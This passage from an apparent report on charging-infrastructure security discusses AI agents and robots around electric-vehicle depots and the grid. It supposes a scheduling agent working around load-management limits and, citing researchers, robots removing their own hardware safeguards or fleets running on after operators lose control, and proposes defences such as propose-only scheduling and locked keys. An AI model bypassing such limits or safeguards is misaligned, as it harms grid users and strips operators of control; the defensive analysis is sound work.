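Working around restrictions is the most relevant behaviour for charging. Load management is a restriction, and an agent whose task is to have every car ready by morning might treat it as an obstacle. This is speculative, since Claude was not scheduling cars and many scheduling programs can only produce a timetable. Operators can limit an agent in the same way by letting it only propose a schedule, which a simpler program then checks against the site's limit.

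The September incidents that Anthropic describes do not involve charging equipment. The October report doesn't name the affected organisations, so a charging company could be among them, but nothing in the behaviour it lists suggests one. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of an AI agent breaking into a charger or depot, or accidentally causing serious harm through one.

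### Agents with bodies

Robots might also get around physical limits. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a laboratory for the safety of robots and other physical AI, argue that a machine with access to its own hardware could remove its safeguards, though they give no case in which a robot has done so. A key switch at a depot keeps out an intruder on the network, but a robot with hands could turn it if staff leave the key in the lock. Depots that use robots to plug in cars or do maintenance could keep protective equipment in locked cabinets and the keys elsewhere.

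Alt and colleagues also point out that shutting down a fleet of robots may require visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent connection to the robots would allow a faster shutdown, but an intruder could use it too. Operators can also turn off the chargers, which will eventually stop the fleet. This is too slow for an emergency, since a robotaxi with a full battery can drive for hours, but it would keep a fleet from running indefinitely after its operator lost control of the software.

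### AI as a defender

AI models that can break into systems can also help companies find weaknesses in their own. A charger manufacturer could have a model try to break into every new version of its firmware before release. The median cost of an attempt in the British test was $168, so a company could run more than a thousand for the £200,000 a year that Britain's planned security rules would cost it. Models can also write patches and help with formal verification.

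AI companies have begun giving defenders special access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions, after many had found that ordinary models often refused to help them. Nozomi Networks, which sells security for industrial equipment, has joined an Anthropic programme to help infrastructure operators use AI. Both measures are recent, and neither has yet been shown to make infrastructure safer.

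Charging companies may benefit more slowly than software companies from AI models that find flaws. An intruder can use a flaw as soon as a model finds it, while a defender has to write a patch, test it and install it on every charger, which has sometimes taken years. Manufacturers therefore gain most by looking for flaws before they sell the equipment. Ampyx Cyber recommends reducing the internet exposure of control systems already in use if their owners cannot install patches within days. A depot can do this without waiting for its suppliers.

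### Benefits of coordinated charging

A fleet operator can also use its control over many machines to reduce the strain on a grid. Suppose 2,500 robotaxis each need 40 kilowatt-hours overnight. If they all start at once at 60 kilowatts, they draw 150 megawatts for 40 minutes. If the operator spreads the charging evenly over eight hours, they draw only 12.5 megawatts. Private drivers who all respond to the same cheap tariff have no one to coordinate them, so a well-run fleet could strain local lines less than the same number of private cars.

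Chargers can also help when a power station fails. On the invented 50-hertz grid described earlier, losing the largest station removed 1,500 megawatts, and the frequency settled at 49.5 hertz with all the reserve in use. If 5,000 fast chargers drawing 120 kilowatts each stopped within a second or two, demand would fall by 600 megawatts. The reserve would then supply only 900 megawatts, and the frequency would settle at 49.7 hertz. The cars would charge a little later, and the operator would still have 600 megawatts of fast reserve for another failure.

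These are the same 5,000 chargers whose sudden start lowered the frequency in the original example. Their ability to change demand by 600 megawatts quickly creates both the benefit and the danger, so a rule against all fast changes would remove both. Britain could hardly reach its 2030 target for flexible demand without controlling many devices remotely.

A fleet can keep much of the benefit without giving its central system so much control. Each charger could measure the grid's frequency and gradually reduce its power as the frequency fell, with no command from the network. A hard-wired circuit could do this. Because the circuit would only lower the charger's power when the frequency was low, an intruder could not use it to deepen a shortage. The central system would still schedule the charging.
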